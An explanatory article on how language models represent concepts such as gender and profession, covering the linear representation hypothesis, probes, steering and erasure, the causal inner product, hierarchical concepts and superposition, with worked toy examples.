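# Entangled Concept Representations in Neural Networks and Why They Matter

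## How a neural network represents a concept

A neural network turns its input into numbers, and anything it computes about the input must be encoded in those numbers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the numbers represent. Much of the field looks for concept representations, which are patterns of internal activity that vary with a human concept, such as the gender of the person a sentence describes. Loosely, two representations are entangled when researchers cannot read or change one without also reading or changing part of the other. Gender and profession are a good test pair because the text that language models learn from associates them (nurses with women, surgeons with men), and there are practical reasons to separate them, for instance when software sorts job candidates.

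### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gendered language in language models, reports that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has 28 layers and 3,072 numbers per activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds an update to the residual stream, which *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) calls a running per-layer state. Researchers usually take activations from this stream. A text such as a biography has dozens of tokens, but most tools need one list per text, so researchers either average the activations over the tokens or keep only the last token's activation, because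 by then the model has processed all the earlier text.

A person learns very little from reading the entries one at a time. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes them as a long list of numbers "without a clear meaning". But each list of 3,072 numbers is also a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the arrangement of these points can be meaningful even when the individual entries are not.

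Subtracting the point for "king" from the point for "queen" gives an arrow from "king" to "queen". If the same arrow, starting from "man", ends near "woman", it can plausibly be called a gender direction. Researchers first noticed such regularities in word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that older systems assigned to each word. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates the idea with a flat plane on which "king" has one component along a "male" direction and another along a "royal" direction. The distance of a point along a direction is the dot product of their two lists of numbers (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the direction's length. For a gender direction, this distance serves as a gender score.

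"King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank in a pack of cards, and the subtraction does not exclude these other differences. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) lists this kind of ambiguity as a limitation of methods that rely on pairs of single words.

### The linear representation hypothesis

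The general claim that networks represent concepts as directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a compact version:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept present in the input. Under this formula, the activation for a sentence about a female nurse is the sum of a "female" vector, a "nurse" vector and a vector for each other concept the network detects. These vectors need not be perpendicular, and they cannot all be perpendicular when a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

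What would it take for the hypothesis to be true of gender? Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three things people mean by it:

- **Subspace.** The differences "woman" minus "man", "queen" minus "king" and so on all lie along one line.
- **Measurement.** A linear formula applied to the activation gives the probability that the concept has a certain value.
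- **Intervention.** Adding a suitable vector changes the concept's value and leaves other concepts alone.

Only the intervention sense requires that changing the target concept leave everything else unchanged. Park and colleagues apply this requirement only to concepts that can vary independently of each other. Gender and language qualify because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Gender and profession also qualify because both men and women work as nurses and surgeons, even if in unequal numbers. Park and colleagues then prove that the three senses fit together under certain assumptions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proof covers only a model's last layer, while most studies find that probing and editing work best in the middle layers.

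Lee and colleagues also criticize how loosely the field uses the term. The strong version, that all concepts are directions, has known counterexamples. The weak version, that some are, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the claim didn't cover the counterexample. Lee and colleagues propose that any such claim should name the model, layer and concept it covers and the data used to test it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that there is a family of hypotheses rather than a single one.

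This matters for gender, which studies define in different ways. Lee and colleagues contrast one study in which "gender" means the change from "king" to "queen" with another that examines gender bias in sentences, such as one about asking a nurse a question. The two studies may not have found the same direction. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) calls gender contested and multifaceted, and acknowledges that treating it as a single feminine-to-masculine dimension is a simplifying assumption.

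The best-known exceptions to the one-direction picture are circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes language models in which the seven days of the week lie in order around one ring and the twelve months around another. A ring places Sunday next to Monday instead of at the opposite end of a line, and "two days from Saturday" can be found by moving two places round.

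A ring needs two dimensions, but any two ordinary directions also span a plane, so needing two dimensions is not enough to make a representation an exception. Engels and colleagues therefore count a representation as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift splits it into simpler parts, either two that vary independently or two that are never active together. On their account, a representation of latitude and longitude might split into parts that vary independently, and a representation of the current word's language might split into parts that are never active together. The ring of weekdays does not split in either way. Lee and colleagues list other unusual shapes, including spirals for numbers and concentric shells for a word's position in a sequence.

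Most of these studies treat gender as having two values, which gives it a natural contrast, but profession has dozens of values, and "nurse" has no opposite to subtract. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without a natural contrast, such as whether a text is about an animal. In practice, a concept like profession takes up several directions, and all the combinations of those directions form a concept subspace.

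### Tools for reading and changing activations

A **probe** reads activations and leaves them as they are. The researcher runs a few thousand labelled texts through the model, records the activation of each at a chosen layer, and fits a simple classifier to predict the label. The usual choice is logistic regression:

P(female | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Fitting sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Accuracy on held-out texts shows how well a linear formula can recover the label from that layer. The weights form a vector, so they also define a direction. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of a Dutch language model, uses the weight vector of a similar classifier as the model's gender direction and scores words by their projection onto it.

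Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a concept is readable at a layer from whether the model uses it there to produce its output, and a probe tests only whether it is readable. Park, Choe and Veitch warn that if French text in the sample were disproportionately about men, the weights of a probe for French could include maleness too.

The **difference-in-means vector** is simpler still, and also only reads. Average the activations of the texts about women, average those of the texts about men, and subtract:

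u = mean(h | female) − mean(h | male)

Cyberey and colleagues describe it as the most widely used way to get a steering vector. EleutherAI, a research group, has published a theoretical argument for it. If the model relies on a linear formula that predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess would, that formula must have a positive dot product with u. Adding u to an activation therefore always increases the formula's output, even if the researcher doesn't know the formula.

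EleutherAI counts this as a strength, because labels are often slightly wrong and the model may use a concept that only correlates with the labelled one. The same theorem is a problem for anyone who wants to change only gender, because if a linear formula for "nurse" predicts gender better than a constant guess, adding u also raises that formula's output.

**Steering** changes activations while the model runs and leaves its weights alone. The researcher picks a layer, a direction u and a strength c, and at that layer replaces each activation by

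h′ = h + c·u

A positive c shifts the activation towards "female" and a negative c shifts it towards "male". The later layers then use h′ in place of the original activation. The shift is usually the same for every input, but Cyberey and colleagues scale it by how far each activation already lies along the direction, so a strongly gendered sentence gets a large correction and a neutral one gets almost none. Setting their coefficient to −1 removes the component along the direction entirely.

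Taking a concept out in this way leads to **erasure**, which changes activations so that a classifier can no longer recover the concept from them. *LEACE* (2023) gives the standard version for linear classifiers. Its central result is that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. One half of the proof is easy to see. A linear formula's average output over a class depends only on the class average, so if women and men share the same average, the formula gives the same output for both on average, and (for the usual convex measures of error) its remaining variation can only hurt. Erasing gender therefore means making the two averages coincide, and the aim of *LEACE* is to do this while moving the activations as little as possible. The procedure runs as follows:

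1. Subtract the overall average from the activation.
2. Rescale the space so that the data vary equally in all directions ("whitening").
3. Find the part of the activation that lies in the subspace correlated with the concept.
4. Undo the rescaling and subtract that part from the original activation.

For a two-valued concept this comes down to sliding each activation along the difference-in-means vector u:

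h′ = h − u · [uᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [uᵀΣ⁻¹u]

where μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activations vary together. The fraction is a single number that sets how far to slide. Steering and erasure are close relatives, and *MidSteer* proves that the common steering recipe for removing a concept is a special case of this kind of erasure. The guarantee has a limit, though. It covers linear classifiers only, and two groups with the same average may still differ in their spread, which a more flexible classifier could exploit.

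All of these tools start from a concept the researcher has chosen and labelled. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) starts without one. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large dictionary. In the form Engels and colleagues use, it computes

f = ReLU(E·h), ĥ = D·f

The matrix E turns the activation h into a list f of item strengths, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. D then adds up the items' directions, each weighted by its strength, to give an approximate copy ĥ of the activation. Training penalises both the squared distance between h and ĥ and the number of items in use. The second penalty is needed because the dictionary has more items than the activation has entries, so the copy could otherwise be spread over many of them.

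Each item, or SAE feature, has its own direction and its own level of activity on any given text. Researchers don't choose the features' meanings in advance. They work them out afterwards, typically by looking at the texts on which a feature is active, and may find something as narrow as "words that begin with w". Researchers use an SAE mainly to read activations, but they can also use it to change them by turning one feature's strength up or down and passing the result back to the model.

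### The Bias in Bios dataset

To test whether a tool aimed at gender also affects profession, researchers need texts labeled with both. Much of the work uses biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected for *Bias in Bios* from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, kept 28 common occupations and removed duplicates. This left 397,340 English biographies with a median length of 72 tokens.

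The occupation label comes from the first sentence, which the classifier does not see. The paper's invented example is Nancy Lee, who "is a registered nurse". The classifier has to predict "nurse" from the remaining details, which are her graduation from Lehigh University and her experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. The gender label comes from pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that using two genders is a simplification that erases people who do not fit it. For some experiments, they also "scrub" the text by deleting the first name and words such as "she", "his" and "mrs".

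The collection is unbalanced by occupation and by gender, which affects how to interpret results based on it. Professors account for 118,400 of the biographies and rappers for 1,406, so a classifier that always predicted "professor" would be right about 30% of the time. Few occupations have close to equal numbers of men and women. In the test set, for example, 14.6% of the surgeons are women. Even within one occupation, gender may correlate with other content because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest, men and women may describe themselves differently or work in different specialties.

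### When one direction carries two concepts

The sum formula for activations makes the problem easy to state. Imagine a sample of biographies in which 10% of the women and 1% of the men are nurses, and suppose that gender and nursing are the only things that differ between the two groups. The difference-in-means vector for gender is then

u = c(gender) + 0.09 · c(nurse)

where c(gender) is the "female" vector minus the "male" one, and 0.09 is the gap between the two shares. With 28 professions there is one such term for each, positive where women are over-represented and negative where men are. A reading along u is then partly a reading of profession, and a man's biography scores as slightly more female if he is a nurse. An edit along u is partly an edit of profession. Steer with a strength of 5, and the activation receives 0.45 of the nurse vector, nearly half of what a real nurse's biography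 would contribute.

In this toy case, the extra terms are easy to remove by sampling as many women as men from every profession. Whether that is enough in a real model depends on how the model stores the two concepts and how its later layers process an edited activation.

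## What it means for two concepts to be entangled

When researchers call gender and profession entangled, they may mean any of four things:

- Data correlation: the two concepts occur together in the text or in the world. Most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women.
- Estimate contamination: the direction a researcher computes for one concept contains part of another. A gender vector that includes 0.09 of the nurse vector is an example.
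- Geometric overlap: the model's own directions for the two concepts are not perpendicular.
- Downstream coupling: changing one concept's representation changes the other concept in later layers or in the output. A researcher makes an activation more female, and the model becomes likelier to write "nurse".

Geometric overlap and downstream coupling are properties of the model, data correlation is a property of the text, and estimate contamination is an error in the researcher's measurement. A model small enough to work through by hand shows how they differ.

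### A clean model and a contaminated estimate

Let gender g be +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and let profession p be +1 for a nurse and −1 for a surgeon. Half of the biographies are about women. In 90% of them gender and profession match, meaning that the person is a female nurse or a male surgeon, so the correlation between g and p is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The model's activation for a biography is

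h = g·u + p·v + noise

where u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.1 in every direction. Gender and profession could hardly be stored more separately than this.

A researcher who doesn't know u estimates it with the difference-in-means vector. Among the women, the average of p is 0.8, so their average activation is u + 0.8v. For the men it is −u − 0.8v. Subtracting gives

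2u + 1.6v

which points about 39 degrees away from u. Scaled to length 1 and used to score gender, this vector gives a female nurse 1.41, a female surgeon 0.16, a male nurse −0.16 and a male surgeon −1.41. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, so about 31% of the female surgeons and male nurses end up on the wrong side of zero. Overall accuracy is still 97%, because such people make up only a tenth of the sample. Reading along u itself would misclassify fewer than one biography in a thousand.

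The vector is even worse for editing. Adding 2u + 1.6v to a male surgeon's activation moves it the full two units from man to woman, but also 1.6 of the two units from surgeon to nurse.

A linear discriminant does better because it also uses the variation within each group. It multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the within-group covariance, which here amounts to dividing each component by its own variance. Among the women, only noise varies along u, with variance 0.1. Along v their professions vary too, which adds 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and makes 0.46 in total. The two components become 2/0.1 = 20 and 1.6/0.46 = 3.48, so the discriminant direction is proportional to

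10u + 1.74v

This is about 10 degrees from u, and it misclassifies only 0.5% of the female surgeons and male nurses.

The remaining 10 degrees help predict gender, because the reading along u is noisy and a person's profession provides extra evidence. With a noise variance of 0.01 the angle would fall to about 1 degree, and with a variance of 1 it would rise to about 30. But a researcher who only wants the model's gender direction has no use for that evidence. Sampling equal numbers of all four kinds of person removes it. The average of p is then zero for both women and men, and both methods recover the direction of u, apart from sampling noise.

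### Reading and writing with tilted directions

Balanced sampling cannot help if the model's own directions overlap. Suppose that g and p are now uncorrelated, but v is tilted towards u so that u·v = 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, gives the general formula: if an activation is a·u + b·v, reading it along u gives

a + b(u·v)

The second term is cross-talk from the other concept. Reading profession along v likewise gives p + 0.3g, so a woman scores 0.6 higher than a man with the same job.

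The researcher adds 2u to the activation to change a man into a woman, which raises the profession reading along v by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Nurses and surgeons of the same gender are two units apart on this reading, so the edit appears to move a surgeon 30% of the way to being a nurse, even though the amount of v in the activation has not changed.

A clean reading of gender needs a direction perpendicular to v. Subtracting from u its component along v gives

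r = u − 0.3v

The dot product of r with v is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and its dot product with u is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Reading along r therefore gives 0.91g plus noise, with no contribution from profession, and dividing by 0.91 recovers g.

The vector r is the wrong one to use for editing. The activation contains g·u, so changing g by two units means adding 2u. Adding 2r = 2u − 0.6v would also subtract 0.6v, which would make the activation represent "nurse" 30% less strongly. A direction used for reading a concept has to ignore every other concept, but an edit has to use the vector with which the model stores the concept. These directions are the same only if the concept's vector is perpendicular to all the others. This is one reason why the weights of an excellent gender probe can make a poor steering vector.

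Reading gender cleanly also weakens the signal. At equal length, r picks up 95% as much of the gender signal as u does, because an overlap of 0.3 gives a factor of √(1 − 0.3²). With an overlap of 0.9, the factor would be only 0.44, and noise would matter far more. Under superposition, there may be no direction perpendicular to all the other concepts, in which case some cross-talk is unavoidable. Svozil estimates its typical size as √(k/d) when k concepts of similar strength are active at once and their directions are random in d dimensions. For 100 active concepts in 3,072 dimensions, that is about 0.18 of the signal. In the worst case, the contributions all have the same sign and add up to much more.

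### Each relation without the others

Whether an edit has consequences depends on how the later layers read the activation, not on overlap alone. Adding 2u changes their reading of profession if they read it along v, but not if they read it along v − 0.3u. Svozil likewise warns that perpendicular directions guarantee only that a linear reading has no cross-talk. The concepts may still be logically related, correlated in the data, or causally connected inside the model.

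With small changes, the same toy model can show each of the four relations alone:

| The only relation present | Correlation of g and p | Gender vector the researcher computes | u·v | Direction along which later layers read profession | Change in that reading after adding 2u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data correlation | 0.8 | 2u | 0 | v | 0 |
| Estimate contamination | 0 | 2u + 0.4v | 0 | v | 0 |
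| Geometric overlap | 0 | 2u | 0.3 | v − 0.3u | 0 |
| Downstream coupling | 0 | 2u | 0 | v + 0.5u | 1 |

In the data-correlation row, gender and profession are correlated in the world, but the researcher has balanced the sample, so the correlation doesn't contaminate the estimate. In the contamination row, gender and profession are unrelated in the world, but the researcher has only 20 biographies of women and 20 of men. By chance, 12 of the women and 8 of the men are nurses, so the estimate is 11 degrees off, ignoring noise.

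Two concepts can be coupled downstream without being correlated, as an example from ordinary English shows. Writers sometimes say "male nurse" but rarely say "female nurse". A later layer could compute whether a person's gender is unusual for their profession and use the result to decide whether to mention gender. In a balanced sample, half of the women and half of the men are in professions where their gender is unusual, so being unusual in this way is uncorrelated with gender. But changing any one person's gender still changes whether it is unusual for their profession.

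### When two concepts count as unrelated

When an edit to one concept also changes a second, that change is a fault only if the second concept should have stayed the same. For example, changing "he" to "she" is acceptable when the edit makes a sentence's subject female. Researchers therefore need a way to decide which concepts an edit should leave unchanged.

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values has a well-defined counterfactual output, meaning a version of the output that differs only in those concepts. Gender is causally separable from both language and profession. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable, because no word can switch to French and to Russian at the same time.

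How often a combination of two concepts occurs does not affect whether they are separable, so gender and profession are separable at a correlation of 0.8 and would still be separable at 0.99. By this criterion, a gender edit that turns surgeons into nurses has a side effect, meaning that it changes something it did not target.

Pregnancy is a harder case because the correct result depends on the definition of gender. If "gender" means biological sex, "pregnant" and "male" can't be combined, so an edit that changes a pregnant woman into a man should also remove the pregnancy. If it means the gender a person identifies with, some men have been pregnant, so the edit should leave the pregnancy alone, and removing it would be a side effect. Researchers can't apply the criterion until they have chosen a definition.

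For some nouns, grammatical gender can differ from the gender of the person described. The French noun "sentinelle" (sentry) is feminine even when the sentry is a man, and the German "Mädchen" (girl) is neuter. For many job titles, however, the two are tied together. A male nurse is "un infirmier", a female nurse is "une infirmière", and using the feminine form for a man is normally an error. An edit that changes the person's gender in a French biography should therefore change the job title's ending but keep the job.

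### The causal inner product

Separability concerns what concepts mean, and Park and colleagues connect it to geometry. They start from the fact that a model's behaviour does not determine the angles between its vectors. A language model's last layer has a vector γ(y) for each word or word piece y that the model can output. Given an activation h, the model assigns y a probability proportional to exp(h·γ(y)). If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and every activation by the inverse transpose of A, the dot products h·γ(y) stay the same, and so do the probabilities. But the angles between word vectors can change a great deal. For example, a suitable A would change the toy model's 73-degree angle to 90 degrees.

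*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* distinguishes versions of the hypothesis by which representations count as the same. If two sets of vectors related by an invertible matrix count as the same representation, then "gender and profession are perpendicular" is a claim about the model only once someone specifies how to measure angles.

Park and colleagues choose the measure that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular, and call it the causal inner product. Their working formula replaces the ordinary dot product of two vectors a and b with

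⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b

where C is the covariance matrix of the output word vectors. The justification is an assumption about vocabulary: if someone draws a word at random from the model's word list and it turns out to be French, this says almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Even with this assumption, a whole class of inner products remains possible. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing one and take the simplest.

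It matters that each word counts once, however common it is. Suppose a vocabulary has four words, one for each combination of gender and profession, with word vectors g·u + p·v and the tilt of 0.3 as before. Counting each word once gives C = uuᵀ + vvᵀ, which removes the tilt and makes ⟨u, v⟩ exactly zero. If the words were instead weighted by their frequency in biographies, and gender and profession had a correlation of 0.8 there, that correlation alone would give u and v a cosine of −0.8 and make them look strongly opposed.

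The causal inner product also converts between reading and writing directions. In the last layer, the model reads concepts using output word vectors. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are h·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), so the difference between the two word vectors is a reading direction for gender. A writing direction for gender must raise these log-odds and be perpendicular to the reading direction of every concept separable from gender. Park and colleagues prove that multiplying the reading direction by C⁻¹ gives such a vector. In the four-word example, u is the reading direction, and C⁻¹u is proportional to u − 0.3v. This reverses the roles the two vectors had in the activation example, where the model used u to store gender rather than to read it.

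Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, using 27 concepts that pairs of words can express, such as male to female, singular to plural and English to French. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words shared a direction; the exception was thing to part. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Some overlaps made sense. For example, capitalisation overlapped with most of the language pairs, possibly because German capitalises all nouns and English only proper ones.

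They also edited activations. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding the gender vector at increasing strength made "queen" the most likely, while the log-odds of "King" over "king" hardly changed. This is good evidence that gender can be changed separately from capitalisation in the last layer. However, the 27 concepts don't include profession, and capitalisation is much easier to separate from gender than profession is, because it has no strong association with women or men.

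### Concepts that contain other concepts

Some concepts overlap because of what they mean. Every mammal is an animal, so "mammal" and "animal" cannot vary independently. In a later paper, Park and colleagues extend the theory to such hierarchies by also requiring that strengthening "animal" not change the odds of a mammal relative to a bird. If it did, the vector for "animal" would represent some mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

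From this they derive that every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector. If "dog" had a larger one than "cat", making the output more animal-like would also favour dogs over cats. They then prove that, under the causal inner product, the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference

mammal − animal

and also to bird − mammal. It is not perpendicular to the mammal vector itself, which consists of the animal vector plus a perpendicular addition. If the addition is as long as the animal vector, the cosine between "animal" and "mammal" is 0.71. "Mammal" and "bird" share the animal part, so their cosine is 0.5 if their additions are perpendicular to each other.

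This kind of overlap should be there, and removing it would damage the concepts. Similarly, "nurse" and "surgeon" should share whatever "health worker" contributes, and an edit that weakens "health worker" should weaken both. On the biological definition of gender, being pregnant implies being female, just as being a mammal implies being an animal, so the vector for "pregnant" should contain the vector for "female".

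To test the theory, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They estimated vectors for 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts in Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, and found the predicted right angles. The right angles disappeared under the ordinary dot product. When they added the plant-to-animal vector in an editing test, the log-odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.13 on average, while those of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06.

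Individual word pairs often shifted noticeably between reptile and mammal, but the shifts cancelled in the average. The standard deviation of the reptile–mammal change across word pairs was 1.22, which corresponds to a factor of more than three in the odds. The edit is therefore not clean for a user who cares whether one particular word becomes more likely.

The method works only in the last layer, where output word vectors are available, and only for concepts that single tokens can express. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that it cannot handle "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player, and develops another method for the intermediate layers. The explanation for the right angles is also disputed. Park and colleagues derive them from the requirements a usable concept vector would have to meet. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models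 Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a similar hierarchical arrangement from how often words appear near one another, and concludes that this arrangement does not require exactly perpendicular concept directions.

### Right angles between meaningless concepts

A more serious objection is that the right angles may show nothing about meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of both papers, ran the original code on five categories of random objects, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These categories showed the same apparent right angles as the animals, as did concepts built on random word vectors from an untrained model. Words for joy, which one might expect to score negative on a sadness axis, clustered around zero.

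The critique attributes this to the rescaling by C⁻¹, which pushes all word vectors towards being perpendicular to one another. If they were exactly perpendicular, any invented hierarchy would pass the test. For example, if three words have perpendicular unit vectors a, b and c, we can call all three "bleggs" and the first a "lant". The blegg vector is the average (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. Their dot product and the blegg vector's squared length are both 1/3, so the blegg vector is perpendicular to lant − blegg. Gemma has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors cannot all be exactly perpendicular. But two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02, which is hard to distinguish from a right angle on a plot.

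Kiho Park, the first author of both papers, replied that the emotion plot did not use an estimated joy vector. When he computed one from the same words, its cosine similarity with the sadness vector was 0.22. This mild similarity is expected if both vectors contain a vector for "emotion". He agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and his group added several.

One new baseline replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference was then far from zero, so high dimension alone does not explain the hierarchical result. Another baseline shuffled the word vectors, so that "mammal" became an arbitrary set of words inside a larger arbitrary set called "animal". The right angles remained, which supports much of the objection, because one word list containing the other is enough to produce them. Park's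 group therefore estimated each concept from its own random 70% of the words, so that the child's sample no longer lay wholly inside the parent's. The right angles then remained for the original vectors but broke down for the shuffled ones.

This restores support for the claim about hierarchies, at least for the last layer, but it helps much less with pairs like gender and profession. The theory predicts that separable concepts have perpendicular vectors, but two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular anyway. A cosine near zero between gender and profession would therefore be only weak evidence that a model separates them.

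Departures from the right angle are more informative, and Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) analysed them in *When Language Representations Interact*. They studied Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using four Germanic and four Romance languages, which form 28 pairs such as English to French. Most pairs with no language in common were nearly perpendicular to each other under the causal inner product. Marinov and colleagues accept that rescaling in high dimensions alone can produce this, so they looked at which pairs deviated. The deviations followed known relationships between languages, and German overlapped with capitalisation, as it did in the LLaMA-2 study.

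The overlap also appeared in whole passages of text. The Italian-to-Portuguese direction partly separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, although Marinov and colleagues used neither language to construct it, while the male-to-female direction did not separate them. Adding the language vectors to activations shifted the log-odds of individual words as expected, but gave only limited control over longer generated text.

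The evidence comes from related European languages in the Latin alphabet. Dictionary and machine translations stand in for true counterfactual pairs, and some shared spellings may inflate the overlap. Even so, the design suits gender and profession better than a test of whether their directions are at right angles. If the overlap between a profession's direction and the gender direction rose with the profession's share of women, neither rescaling nor high dimensionality could easily explain it.

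## Why training mixes concepts together

An overlap that followed the share of women in each profession would have to come from training, because training sets all of a model's directions. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which slightly reduces the error on some examples. Separating gender from profession lowers that error only if it improves the model's predictions. There are three main explanations for the mixing: the model may have too few dimensions for all the concepts, overlapping directions may help it predict, or training may end in a solution that mixes concepts even though one that separates them exists.

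### Too few dimensions

Researchers have no complete list of the concepts in a real language model, so Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on concepts they had made up. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per concept. A number is zero when its concept is absent, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers and then restore it:

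h = W·x, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

Here h is the activation, and each column of W is the direction of one concept. The network reads each concept along the direction it uses to write it, adds an offset b, and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with extra weight on the concepts that Elhage and colleagues marked as important.

How a network stores five concepts in two dimensions depends on how often the concepts are present. When all five are always present, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

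The smallest case, two equally important concepts and one dimension, shows why rarity matters. The network can store one concept and ignore the other, or store them in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h then stands for the first concept and a negative h for the second. This goes wrong only when both are present and partly cancel. If each is present with probability p, independently of the other, the expected squared errors are

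ignoring one concept: p/3 − p²/4

sharing the dimension (with b = 0): p²/3

For concepts that are present 5% of the time, sharing cuts the error about 19-fold, from 0.016 to 0.0008. For concepts that are always present, it raises the error fourfold, from 0.083 to 0.33. Sharing helps only because the ReLU sets the absent concept's negative reading to zero. A linear network never gains by storing more concepts than it has dimensions.

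Concepts that share dimensions produce cross-talk, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and all other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. If only one concept is present, its two neighbours have readings of 0.31, which a negative offset can remove, and the other two have readings of −0.81, which the ReLU removes. But if both neighbours of an absent concept are present at full strength, the absent concept has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, while the two present concepts have readings of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 each. Such combinations are too rare to outweigh the benefit of storing five concepts instead of two.

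Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Real networks differ in having thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions, unlike the number of exactly perpendicular ones, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample to the idea that independent concepts can always have perpendicular directions. Its three concepts are the signs of a point's three coordinates. Each sign can flip without the others, so the concepts are causally separable, but a model that stores them in a plane cannot make all three directions mutually perpendicular. Switching to a causal inner product doesn't help, because no inner product on a plane allows three mutually perpendicular directions.

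Gao and colleagues conclude that changing one of these concepts inevitably affects others. This is right if later layers read all three linearly, but a ReLU can remove some of the effects of the overlap. For example, three rare concepts might lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. When one is present alone, the readings for the other two are −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. If a researcher then adds a second concept to that activation, the reading for the first falls from 1 to 0.5. Steering probably often causes this interference, since it adds a concept to activations that already contain many others.

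The number of dimensions a model needs to store concepts depends on how its later layers read them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider m concepts of which at most k are present at once. If the concepts can be read with any algorithm, about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough, which is a classical result. If a single dot product has to recover each concept to within a fixed error ε, about k²·log m dimensions are enough, and Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement can work with far fewer.

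A space with k²·log m dimensions is enough to keep interference low. Interference from k concepts stays below ε if no two directions overlap by more than ε/k. Overlaps between random directions shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. The log m factor accounts for the largest overlap among all the pairs.

A model can therefore store a huge number of concepts, m, because squaring m only doubles log m. The number present at once, k, is far more restrictive, because ten times as many require roughly a hundred times the dimensions. This requirement comes from a guarantee that covers every possible combination of k concepts, but Svozil's estimate of typical cross-talk, √(k/d), stays constant if d grows only in proportion to k.

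Garg and colleagues also show that a model can store concepts along heavily overlapping directions and still read them accurately, if it reads each concept along a direction that avoids the others, like r in the earlier two-concept example.

### Concepts that occur together

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, which comes from a shortage of dimensions, from structural interference, which occurs between concepts that share dimensions because of real structure in the data. If a shortage of dimensions were the only cause of overlap, gender would be as likely to overlap with the weather as with nursing.

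Elhage and colleagues studied such structure using training data in which some concepts always appeared together, though at independent strengths. When there was room, training gave these concepts perpendicular directions. In a network with 10 dimensions and two groups of 10 linked concepts, the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular, and the overlap was between groups. This makes sense because concepts interfere most harmfully when they are present at the same time. With less room, linked concepts ended up side by side, and with even less, the network merged them and stored only their sum. Concepts that never appeared together took opposite directions.

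Merging gender and profession would lose important information. Suppose a model has room for only one number per person in the biographies where gender and profession match 90% of the time. If it stores g + p and estimates each concept as half of that sum, it is exactly right about every female nurse and male surgeon. For female surgeons and male nurses, the sum is zero, so the model can't tell their gender or their profession. The average error is small because these two groups make up only 10% of the biographies, but they account for all of it.

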